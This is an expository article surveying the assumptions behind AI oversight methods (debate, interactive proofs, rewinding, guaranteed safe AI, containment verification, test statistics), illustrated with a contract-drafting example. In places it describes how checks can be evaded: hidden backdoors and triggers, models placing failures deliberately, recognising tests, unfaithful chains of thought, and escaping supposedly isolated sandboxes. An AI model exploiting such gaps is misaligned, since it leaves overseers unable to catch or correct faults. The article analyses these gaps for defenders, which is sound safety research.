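# Minimal assumptions for the oversight and verification of AI systems

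## Oversight methods and the assumptions behind them

An oversight method is a procedure by which people, or programs that people trust, judge the outputs or behaviour of an AI model, in training or in use. When developers train large language models, human raters score the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. Before and after release, testers probe the model for dangerous abilities, and monitoring software tracks its behaviour. Oversight gets harder as models take on work that people cannot check in the time they have, or cannot check at all. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system.

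Every oversight method proposed so far rests on assumptions, which are conditions on the model, the task, the judge or the overseer's access that the method needs for its conclusion but does not establish. Some are mild and easy to confirm, but others come close to assuming that the model is trustworthy, which is what the overseer wanted to find out.

### A contract too long to read

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a developer training a language model to draft legal contracts. Whether a passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, and small mistakes matter. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. To give a draft a training label (the score from which the model learns), a lawyer would have to be sure of every passage, but the developer cannot afford a full reading each time.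 Suppose a draft has 200 passages and the lawyer has time to read ten.

She could draw ten passages at random and approve the draft if all ten are sound. If 20 of the 200 passages are faulty, her sample contains at least one of them about two times in three. If only one is faulty, she finds it one time in twenty. Sampling therefore supports her approval only if a bad contract has faults in many places, and often it doesn't, because a single clause can ruin a contract. She must also recognise a fault when she reads it, and the fault must be visible within one passage. She would miss a contradiction between clause 12 and clause 140 even if her sample included one of them.

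Alternatively, a second model could read the whole draft and direct the lawyer to the worst passage it finds, while the first model defends its work. This is a form of debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The lawyer reads very little, and even a single faulty clause can be found. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, write that the two models must have the right incentives to debate and equal abilities, and that one of them must be truthful. If the second model misses the faulty clause or doesn't report it, the lawyer sees the same thing she would have seen with a clean draft.

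Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The lawyer, or a program she uses, could read it for signs that the model slipped in a clause on purpose. This helps only if the chain of thought reflects what produced the draft. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite earlier findings that a chain of thought can omit factors that biased the answer, and conclude that nobody can rely on a model's explanation to show how it reached its answer.

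Finally, an engineer could examine the model's weights instead of the draft. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does. She would look for internal patterns associated with deception, or for a backdoor, a modification that makes the model behave differently when a trigger appears in its input. Her search is informative only if the harmful pattern exists in a form her tools can find. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the possibility that nobody can detect a backdoor before the model meets its trigger.

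### Prover, verifier and oracle

Much of the exact work on these conditions uses the vocabulary of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that began in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover argues for an answer. A weaker, trusted verifier exchanges messages with the prover and then accepts or rejects the answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) applies the same division to neural networks, with a trusted but computationally limited verifier and one or more powerful provers. In the contract example, the drafting model is the prover, and its claim is that every passage of the draft is acceptable.

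That claim is an answer to a decision problem, a question with a fixed yes-or-no answer for every input. Here the input is a finished draft and the question is whether all its passages are acceptable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues follow the convention of representing such a problem as the set of inputs for which the answer is yes. "Write a good contract" is not a decision problem, because many drafts would do.

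No one can write legal acceptability as a formula, so the theory treats it as an oracle, a function *O* that anyone with access can query but not inspect. *O* takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1. The lawyer's judgement is one example, since it takes a passage and returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable". A database or a web search can also be treated as an oracle. Checking the contract directly means running a short program that queries *O* 200 times and outputs yes if every answer is 1. An efficient oversight method must reach the same result with far fewer queries.

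Papers differ on the human's role. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as the oracle and use a simple set of rules as the verifier. The lawyer then cannot be wrong, because her answers define what is right. Zhang and colleagues make the human the verifier. The lawyer may then misread a passage, so someone has to supply a bound on how often she does.

Two properties describe how good a verifier is.

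- Completeness: if the answer is right, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least *c*.
- Soundness: if the answer is wrong, the verifier accepts it with probability at most *s*, whatever the prover does.

The number *s* is the soundness error. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which *c* equals 1, so a right answer from an honest prover always passes. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A lawyer who rejects every draft has perfect soundness and no completeness, and one who signs everything has the reverse. The lawyer who samples ten passages and never misjudges one has perfect completeness, since a clean draft always passes, but her soundness error is 0.95, because a draft with one bad clause gets past her 19 times in 20.

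A soundness error well below that is easy to shrink by repetition. If a protocol has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1/3, the verifier can run it ten times with fresh randomness and accept only if every run succeeds. The verifier then accepts a wrong answer with a probability of about 1 in 59,000. Repetition is impractical for the lawyer's ten-passage sample, because each repeat means reading another ten passages and she would soon be reading most of the contract.

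### Which models and which inputs a guarantee covers

The words "whatever the prover does" allow for more than one reading, and the readings give guarantees of very different strength.

The worst-case guarantee is the strictest. It holds for every input and every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the verifier works. Chen and colleagues call this statistical soundness. The guarantee still involves chance because the verifier makes random choices, such as which passage to read. The prover can't influence those choices, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about the prover's motives.

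Computational soundness is a weaker guarantee that covers only provers with bounded computing power, usually those that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length). Every real model is bounded in some such way, and the restriction allows more efficient protocols. However, these protocols typically rely on cryptography, whose security rests on unproven mathematical conjectures. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, doubt that this trade-off is prudent for AI oversight. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would, if correct, refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain problems are. If a conjecture of this kind were false, a model might find a way to break the protocol before its overseers did.

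Average-case guarantees are weaker in another way, because they only bound how often a model errs over inputs drawn from some distribution. An ordinary benchmark score estimates this error rate. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Knowing that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks does not tell him whether 42 is right. Similarly, a record of 98 good contracts in 100 does not guarantee that the one on the lawyer's desk is good, and even the average may not hold once clients ask for a different sort of contract.

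Averages have a second problem. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the research agenda of another group at the institute, notes that learning theory usually yields a success rate of 1 − ε for some small ε and treats the failures as randomly scattered. But a sufficiently advanced model could choose where its failures fall. Two bad contracts in a hundred do much more harm if they are the two largest deals of the year than if they are a random two.

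A method can combine worst-case and average-case guarantees, and then it matters which property gets the weaker, average-case one. Amit and colleagues train models to prove their answers to a fixed verifier. Soundness holds in the worst case, but the model's success in convincing the verifier is only an average over inputs. When the model fails to convince the verifier of a correct answer, the user loses time. If soundness held only on average, the failures would be wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

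### Four kinds of assumption

It helps to sort the conditions that oversight methods need by what they are about.

Some assumptions are about the model: that it is truthful, that its computing power is limited, that it behaves in use as it did under test, or that its written reasoning matches the process that produces its answers. Others are about the task. Treating a task as a decision problem assumes that a right answer exists. Sampling also assumes that the task is robust, meaning that the output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The contract task as described is not robust, because changing one answer out of 200 turns a yes into a no.

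Oversight methods also rest on assumptions about the judge. Zhang and colleagues require each application to specify the rates at which a check lets a false claim through and the human carries out the check incorrectly. UK AISI warns in its complexity agenda that human judges' biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges, so asking a second lawyer, for example, may add less than it seems to. Replacing the human with a language model creates a different problem. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a model judging near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones, so completeness and soundness can no longer be assumed.

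The last kind concerns the overseer's access: whether she can choose her questions at random, read the chain of thought, open the weights, or restart the model from an earlier state. Such access can replace trust in the model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser checks one of the *J* requirements of a conference schedule, picked uniformly at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, however cleverly the model answers. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model's honesty, but with 200 requirements it is only a 0.5% chance per check.

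Weakening one assumption often means strengthening another. Debate can handle a fragile task like the contract, but it needs a truthful debater. Chen and colleagues use a single prover that need not be truthful, but they require either a robust task or an oracle with a particular algebraic structure. Guan and colleagues also require a robust task, and their verifier needs enough access to save and restore the model's state. She can then put many questions to the same state, and the model has no record of the others when it answers each one. This reduces the verifier's work and removes the need for cryptography. The soundness proof covers provers with unlimited computing power, but it assumes that the model cannot write to storage that the verifier does not rewind.

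| Method | The model | The task | The judge | The access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of passages | No honesty needed | Faults are widespread and visible within a passage | Recognises a fault on reading it | A random draw after the draft is final |
| Debate, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues | One debater is truthful and able to write out its reasoning | Careful human study could check the reasoning | Human answers define what is correct | Two competing models and a few human answers |
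| Rewinding, as in Guan and colleagues | No memory outside the restored state | Robust to a small fraction of changed answers | Oracle answers define what is correct | Saving and restoring the model's state |
| Human review by small checks, as in Zhang and colleagues | No honesty needed for soundness | Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim | Known bound on mistakes in checking | Questions to the model, no view of its internals |

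### When an assumption fails

When an assumption behind a check fails, the result usually doesn't show it. If the lawyer reads ten passages, finds them all sound and approves the draft, her notes look the same whether the other 190 passages are sound or one of them is ruinous. Similarly, a debate can look normal when both models stay silent about a flaw, and so can a chain of thought that omits the real reason for a clause. In training, the damage compounds because each mistaken approval rewards the model for a fault in the kind of place the check does not cover. An overseer who has written the assumption down can at least test it, or stop relying on the check when circumstances change.

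*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), a UK AISI report written after interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current oversight relies on properties that today's AI systems happen to have, and that many of these are likely to erode. One is that people can read a model's reasoning. Another is that models do not recognise tests and change their behaviour in response, although the possibility that they do already threatens the validity of some audits. The report lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and judges that the methods that might compensate, including inspecting a model's internals, are not yet mature enough. These are expert judgements about likelihood, and the experts disagreed on several points, including whether models will move to forms of reasoning that people cannot read.

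A proof about a protocol does not settle whether a trained system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions that a developer would have to defend in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Alignment Team's agenda condenses the argument into four claims: (1) training has taught the models to play the debate game well, (2) the game rewards correct answers when the models play it well, (3) the models behave similarly after release, and (4) being correct most of the time is enough for safety. A theorem about debate bears only on the second claim, so the other three need separate evidence.

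## What makes an assumption weaker, and what can be shown with none

Assumption A is weaker than assumption B if B implies A but A does not imply B. For example, "the model is honest when it drafts contracts" is weaker than "the model is honest in everything it does". A weaker assumption holds in more of the situations an overseer might face, so a method that needs only the weaker assumption is less likely to fail.

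Many pairs of assumptions are incomparable, meaning that neither implies the other. Debate requires a truthful debater, while the rewinding method requires a model with no memory outside its restored state. A truthful model could still keep hidden notes, and a model that keeps none could still lie. Neither method therefore assumes less in general, although one assumption may be easier to justify for a particular model.

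A conclusion can also have several minimal assumptions. Within a list of candidates, an assumption is minimal if it is enough for the conclusion and no weaker candidate on the list is. Suppose two lawyers each read an entire draft, and their firm rejects it if either objects. Assuming that the first lawyer objects to every faulty draft is enough to conclude that the firm never signs a faulty contract, and so is assuming the same of the second lawyer. If the list contains only claims about one lawyer at a time, both assumptions are minimal. Neither is the weakest, because every sufficient assumption would have to imply the weakest one, and neither of these implies the other.

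Allowing "or" changes this. "Every faulty draft draws an objection from the first lawyer or the second" is weaker than either claim alone and still protects the firm. Joining all the sufficient assumptions with "or" always produces a weakest sufficient assumption, so whether a single weakest one exists depends on the language used to state the candidates.

### Weakest preconditions and weakest environments

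In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), Edsger Dijkstra turned the idea into a method of calculation for computer programs. The weakest precondition of a program *S* for a requirement *R*, written wp(*S*, *R*), is the condition on the starting state that holds exactly when *S* is certain to finish with *R* true. Suppose a program uses *k* to count the passages a lawyer has read, its next instruction is *k* := *k* + 1, and the count must not exceed 10. Replacing *k* with *k* + 1 in the requirement gives *k* + 1 ≤ 10, so the weakest precondition is *k* ≤ 9. The condition *k* ≤ 5 would also work, but it is stronger than necessary. For two instructions in a row, the programmer works backwards, using the weakest precondition of the second as the requirement for the first. A thesis chapter, *Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, generalises the calculation from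 true-or-false conditions to quantities, as a step towards programs that make random choices.

In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer asked the same question about a component's environment. They worked with model checking, which explores every possible execution of a model of a system. When developers check one component alone, they usually let its environment do anything and report a failure if any environment could cause one. Giannakopoulou and colleagues considered this too pessimistic. Their algorithm returns one of three results: the component meets the requirement in every environment, it fails in every environment, or it meets the requirement in exactly those environments that satisfy an assumption, which the algorithm outputs.

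In the paper's example, a component updates a shared variable only while it holds a lock. The requirement is that the component and its environment never update the variable at the same time. The usual check reports a failure because the environment might ignore the lock. The new algorithm instead finds, in three steps, the assumption that the environment updates the variable only while holding the lock.

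1. It combines a model of the component with an error state, which the system enters whenever the requirement fails, and hides the component's internal steps, since the environment cannot control them.
2. It works backwards from the error state. If the component could reach an error by internal steps alone, no environment could prevent it, so the algorithm counts that state as an error too. If the starting state becomes an error, the requirement fails in every environment.
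3. It treats any sequence of environment actions that might lead to an error as one that does, and deletes all such sequences. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

The resulting assumption is useful because of a rule called assume-guarantee reasoning. If component *M*₁ meets requirement *P* in any surroundings that satisfy assumption *A*, and component *M*₂ satisfies *A*, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together meet *P*. The two components can therefore be analysed separately, which helps greatly when one is a neural network.

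### A neural network that steers an aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an experimental system that keeps aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

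The camera, the lighting and the network are too complex to model exactly, so the researchers modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion, with distance and angle divided into ranges. With perfect estimates the model met both requirements, so the controller itself had no fault. They then let the estimates take any value and computed the weakest assumption about them under which the aircraft stayed safe.

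The assumptions were small. At the coarsest setting, the network had nine possible outputs and the assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. At the finest setting, with 303 possible outputs, the assumption had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft, and a laptop computed it in about 82 seconds.

The researchers produced two versions of the assumption. One refers to both the aircraft's true position and the network's estimate of it. A monitor on board may be unable to check this version, because the aircraft may have no way to know its true position except through the network. The other refers only to the estimates, which a monitor can read, but it forbids more. Which assumption is weakest therefore depends on the terms it may use. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that removing terms can only make the weakest assumption more restrictive,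 and that with too few terms there may be no assumption that ensures safety.

Even so, the conditions are much weaker than requiring the network to be accurate. For example, when the aircraft is well to one side of the line and turned sharply, three of the nine possible outputs are safe. Two are wrong, but the controller responds to all three with the same turn. Developers could use such conditions to train and test the network without requiring it to always be right.

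To keep the guarantee, the monitor must abort the run when the network violates the estimates-only assumption, which helps only if stopping is itself safe. The researchers measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and calculated how often it would violate the assumption. The probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks they tried.

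The weak assumption about the network also depends on a strong one about the aircraft. In the model, an aircraft that starts centred and straight stays that way as long as it gets no command to turn. A network that always output "centred and straight" would therefore satisfy the weak assumption, whatever the camera showed. On a real taxiway, a crosswind could push the aircraft off the line while the monitor detected no violation.

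### Why the weakest assumption can be useless

The weakest assumption that implies a conclusion is the conclusion itself, so the search for the weakest assumption, taken literally, has a trivial and useless answer. For example, the weakest assumption that implies a contract is sound is that the contract is sound.

The problem also occurs in less obvious forms. For the lawyer who samples ten passages, the weakest assumption under which she never approves a bad draft is that her sample includes a fault whenever the draft has one. To confirm that, she would have to read the rest of the draft. Likewise, the firm with two lawyers cannot confirm that one of them will object to every faulty draft without some other way of finding the faulty drafts.

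A useful assumption must therefore be one that somebody can check without first settling the conclusion. The assumption that a bad draft has faults in at least a quarter of its passages is stronger than the lawyer needs, but her firm could test it on old contracts. The estimates-only assumption for the aircraft can also be checked, because it concerns the network's outputs, which the monitor can observe even though it cannot observe the aircraft's position, which the conclusion is about. Weakening an assumption often makes it harder to check, so a researcher who improves either weakness or checkability should say what happened to the other.

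### Proving that an assumption cannot be dropped

Researchers usually search for weaker assumptions iteratively. They prove a result, find the step of the proof that uses the assumption, and ask what that step needs. They then weaken the assumption to match and look for a counterexample that would rule out weakening it further.

If at least 51 of the 200 passages in a draft are faulty, the lawyer's random sample of ten will include a faulty one at least 95% of the time. The proof multiplies the chances that each successive draw misses, which depend on the number of faulty passages but not on where they are or how they got there. A result that assumed the faults were accidental could therefore drop that assumption. The guarantee would then also cover a model that hides its faults on purpose, provided that the lawyer draws her sample after the draft is final.

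The assumption about the number of faults is harder to drop. If a draft has a single bad clause in a random position, no way of choosing ten passages gives the lawyer more than a one in twenty chance of finding it, because nothing in the clean passages indicates where the bad one is.

The counterexample applies only to procedures that read ten passages without outside help, so it does not cover debate. Any proof that an assumption is necessary applies to a particular class of methods, and a method outside that class can often avoid the assumption. Similarly, efficient proofs are impossible for arbitrary oracle computations, which is why methods with a single untrusted model place conditions on the task.

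### Rice's theorem

With no assumptions about the model, an overseer would need an algorithm that takes any program and correctly decides whether its behaviour is safe. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such algorithm exists for safety, or for any other property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program *X* and input *w*, whether *X* eventually stops when run on *w*. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it has the safety property "never sends the client's money abroad". Given any *X* and *w*, we could write a new program that first runs *X* on *w* and, if that run ever stops, sends the money abroad. The new program is safe exactly when *X* runs forever on *w*. By checking the new program, the checker could therefore decide whether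 *X* stops on *w*. This would contradict Turing's result, so the checker cannot exist.

The same construction works for any other property of this kind. We choose a program that differs on that property from one that never outputs anything, and the new program imitates the chosen program after *X* stops.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove particular programs safe, especially programs written with a proof in mind. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". An overseer who rejects every program her checker cannot decide keeps soundness but loses some completeness.

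It also does not apply to a fixed model with bounded inputs and outputs. A language model with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length has finitely many possible prompts, so in principle an overseer could try them all. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) gives about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. Reading the weights instead may not work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect.

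### Is a general AI system unverifiable?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) uses Rice's theorem and related results to argue that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI system as safe and guarantee that it will stay safe as it modifies itself. These theorems are well established, but several of the premises the argument uses to connect them to AI systems are poorly supported.

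Gumbau Mezquita treats a general system as a program with unlimited memory and inputs of any length. Real systems are finite, and he accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed finite structure is safe. To extend his argument to finite systems, he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. He concludes that no one can certify safety across all possible hardware configurations. But a developer could certify safety only for the hardware she has, or for every configuration up to some maximum size, and either is a finite check. A specific safety claim may also have a proof that covers all finite structures, even though no algorithm can decide every claim.

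For a single fixed system, his argument is about how much computation checking takes. Checking can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is a worst-case result over possible specifications, and he notes that many may be easier. He also overstates the result when he writes that no sub-exponential procedure exists for the hard cases if P ≠ PSPACE. That conjecture would rule out only polynomial-time procedures, which leaves open running times between polynomial and exponential.

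He further requires the verifier to be sound, complete and fast, but an overseer can do without completeness. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he also uses, likewise affects only completeness. Some true safety claims have no proof in a given formal system, so a careful verifier will reject some safe systems. The paper describes a practical method that accepts such rejections, called proof-carrying code. The AI system must attach a proof of safety before it acts, and the overseer blocks any action without one, including safe actions whose proofs would be too long.

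His central new result concerns self-modification, which he represents as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status. One of his conditions is that the result of a modification depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. Training doesn't meet this condition, because two networks with identical behaviour but different weights can behave differently after the same update.

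This result does not support his inference that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing. A system could keep switching between two programs that its developers have proved safe, one answering in English and the other in French. It would never stop changing, and it would always be safe. The theorem's conditions allow such a system, since they require only that its rule for changing programs would make some other safe program unsafe. He could reply that such a system is not general in his sense, but his formal statement does not exclude systems that aren't.

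Another premise concerns what a verifier can observe. He proves that if a verifier sees a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and approves whenever that behaviour is correct, then some system will pass at every stage while misbehaving on all other inputs. This is a fair warning about behavioural tests. He then extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the code, and anyone who reads a program that ignores its input and prints "0" knows what it does on every input.

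Finally, he argues that supervisors cannot help, because a supervisor adequate for a general system must itself be general and therefore just as unverifiable. He says this defeats debate, among other methods. Interactive proofs avoid the need for an equally general supervisor, because checking one answer with the prover's help can be far easier than predicting everything the prover might do. They do not certify the prover's future behaviour, but many oversight methods are not meant to do that. Without these premises, his argument still rules out an infallible checker for arbitrary programs. He also states that no general theorem can settle whether a particular deployed system will fail.

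### Guarantees about the surroundings

An overseer who wants to assume as little as possible about the model can try to prove something about the system around it. Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of such approaches guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its environment; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. These approaches don't depend on how developers built or trained the AI system, and they don't require anyone to understand its internals.

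The approach puts its assumptions in the world model, where people can examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. The highest category has no world model and makes no assumptions about the world, so the specification must hold in every possible world. They do not expect this to be achievable for social phenomena.

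For human behaviour, one proposal is to weaken the world model. The model would list a set of things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them. A larger set makes the assumption weaker but the proof harder.

Errors in the world model also accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps shows that the system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps.

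Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system would need an accurate picture of the world to carry out dangerous plans reliably, so an accurate model must be possible. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough, but it shows at most that such a model could exist. People might be unable to read it, and a verifier might be unable to prove anything with it. The specification is also difficult, since nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that would cover, for example, all the advice a chatbot might give.

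A narrower approach avoids most of these problems by modelling only the software through which an AI agent acts. When an agent opens a file or sends a message, its model outputs a request, and ordinary software called an agentic framework carries the request out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) represents the model as a procedure with no contents that can return any action whose type is on a fixed list. It proves that the framework never produces an effect that breaks its policy, whatever sequence of these actions it receives.

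The proof has two layers. The first shows that an abstract model of the framework satisfies the policy for every possible sequence of actions. The second matches each step of the more detailed implementation model to an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding effect. By induction, the implementation model satisfies the policy too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both layers and compiles the result into Python.

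Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked every proof in under three seconds. The guarantee requires no assumption about the model's honesty, ability or training, but it does require trust in several other things:

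- the policy, which may leave out something its author cared about;
- the mappings that match the states and effects of the implementation to those of the abstract model;
- effect exclusivity, the condition that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface;
- the code that turns the model's raw output into typed actions and passes them to the framework;
- Dafny's proof checker and compiler.

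Effect exclusivity is the most demanding item on the list. An operating system bug or a forgotten network connection would give the agent a route that the proof does not cover. In 2026, several test environments that developers had believed were isolated turned out not to be. Moon and Varshney recommend placing the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox (software that restricts what a program can reach), which adds protection but has no comparable proof.

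The policy can fail more subtly when part of a valid proof rules nothing out. In one variant of the experiment, the language model that wrote the specification could see the framework's code. It left one field in the template empty because the field did not fit the agent it was describing. The safety condition for that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three quality checks that Moon and Varshney had designed.

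The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If the agent is permitted to "run any command", the guarantee covers little more than the fact that it ran a command. Even a narrow interface limits only the kinds of effect an agent can have, so it cannot guarantee properties such as truthfulness. A verified framework could stop the drafting model from emailing a contract to a stranger or reading another client's files, but it would still let the model save a draft containing a ruinous clause, because the model's task requires saving drafts.

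## What a test result assumes about the model tested

Developers learn most of what they know about a model by running it on test inputs and grading its outputs. Suppose a law firm runs its drafting model on 3,000 requests, lawyers read every draft in full, and none contains a fault. The firm can infer that the model will rarely draft a faulty contract for a client, but only if the test requests are similar enough to clients' requests. A test for an ability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, also assumes that the model did as well as it could.

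### What 3,000 clean results show

If the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests and the tests are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in those 3,000 tests more than 95% of the time. In general, (1 − *p*)^*n* drops to 0.05 when *p* is about ln(20)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. So if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

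Other confidence levels change only the numerator of the bound. In general, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to have a probability of 1 − η of seeing an event that occurs in a fraction ε of tests (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). For 99% confidence, the bound is therefore about 4.6/*n*.

The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the lawyers overlook half of the faulty drafts, the same clean result supports only a weaker bound of 6/*n*, or 0.2%. The bound also applies only to requests from the same source as the tests, so it does not yet cover requests from the firm's clients.

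### From test requests to real ones

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on input *x* by the grader's standard. The failure rate in testing is the average of *f* over test inputs, and the failure rate in use is its average over real inputs. The rule of three bounds the failure rate in testing, but the firm cares about the failure rate in use.

Suppose a program guesses whether an input came from the test or from a client. It runs the model on the input and has the grader mark the result. If the model failed, the program guesses "client", and otherwise it guesses "test". The probability that it guesses "client" is therefore the failure rate in use for clients' requests, and the failure rate in testing for test requests. Computer scientists call the difference between these two probabilities the program's advantage. A program that guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and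 one that is always right has an advantage of 1.

The gap between the two failure rates is therefore exactly this program's advantage. Let δ be the best advantage of any program as complex as the model and grader together. Then, with 95% confidence after *n* clean tests,

failure rate in use ≤ 3/*n* + δ.

A version without the limit on complexity is a standard result in probability. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states that, for any function with values between 0 and 1, the averages under two distributions differ by at most the distributions' total variation distance. This distance is the largest advantage any method can have in telling the distributions apart, even with unlimited computing power. Limiting the complexity makes the assumption weaker, because two sources of inputs can differ in ways that no feasible program could detect. Such differences cannot make the model fail more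 often in use. However, the limit has to allow for whatever the model's weights contain. A model with a secret key in its weights might separate inputs that look alike to every tester, which is one way to hide a trigger.

With *n* = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%. Running ten times as many tests lowers it to 5.01%, and no number of tests can lower it below 5%. If the firm drafts 10,000 contracts a year, the upper bound is about 510 faulty contracts, compared with 10 under the rule of three alone.

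A δ of 0.05, which is small by most standards, means that the best program of the permitted size identifies the source of a request 52.5% of the time when half the requests come from the test and half from clients. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which compares the conditions that self-driving cars meet in different road tests, proves that the total variation distance is twice the amount by which the best classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%. The same conversion applies to δ.

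More careful analysis of the same test results would not help. Srivastava considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on inputs with a certain feature, which is rare in tests and common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that its makers tested mostly without snow and sold to someone in a snowy region. Suppose the feature appears in one test input in 10,000 but in 20% of real ones, and the model fails whenever it appears and never otherwise. By Srivastava's bound, any method of estimating the failure rate in use from 1,000 tests will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average, either for this model or for the safe one. A tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the feature even once. This is a worst-case result for testers who do not know what the feature is, since someone who suspects that snow is a problem can test in snow.

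### The weakest condition that would be enough

A bound on δ assumes more than the firm needs. It covers every program up to a certain size, but the derivation used only the program that flags the model's failures. If clients write longer emails than the testers did and make more spelling mistakes, for example, a program could easily tell real inputs from test inputs, but the model might still fail equally often on both. The weakest sufficient condition is that the model fails no more often on real inputs than on test inputs.

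*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data, shows how different the two conditions are. Two shifts with the same total variation distance can change a classifier's accuracy in opposite directions. Accuracy falls if the shift moves inputs into the region where the classifier makes mistakes, and rises if it moves them out. The paper also reports that the bound from total variation is rarely tight on benchmark data, because real shifts seldom line up with a classifier's mistakes. So 3/*n* + δ is probably too pessimistic for ordinary changes in the inputs. This is less likely for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, since its failures then line up with the difference between the sources.

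The firm cannot check the weaker condition directly without knowing the failure rate on clients' requests, which the test was supposed to predict. An assumption about δ can at least be refuted. Anyone can build a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones, and if it succeeds, δ is at least as large as its advantage. A classifier's failure is much weaker evidence, because a better one might succeed. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* states formally that any fixed classifier gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance.

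### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. To measure it, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A language model acting as judge read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation probably came from a test suite. The researchers chose the questions separately for each judge, because those that worked well on one model could work poorly on another. A transcript's score was the fraction of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

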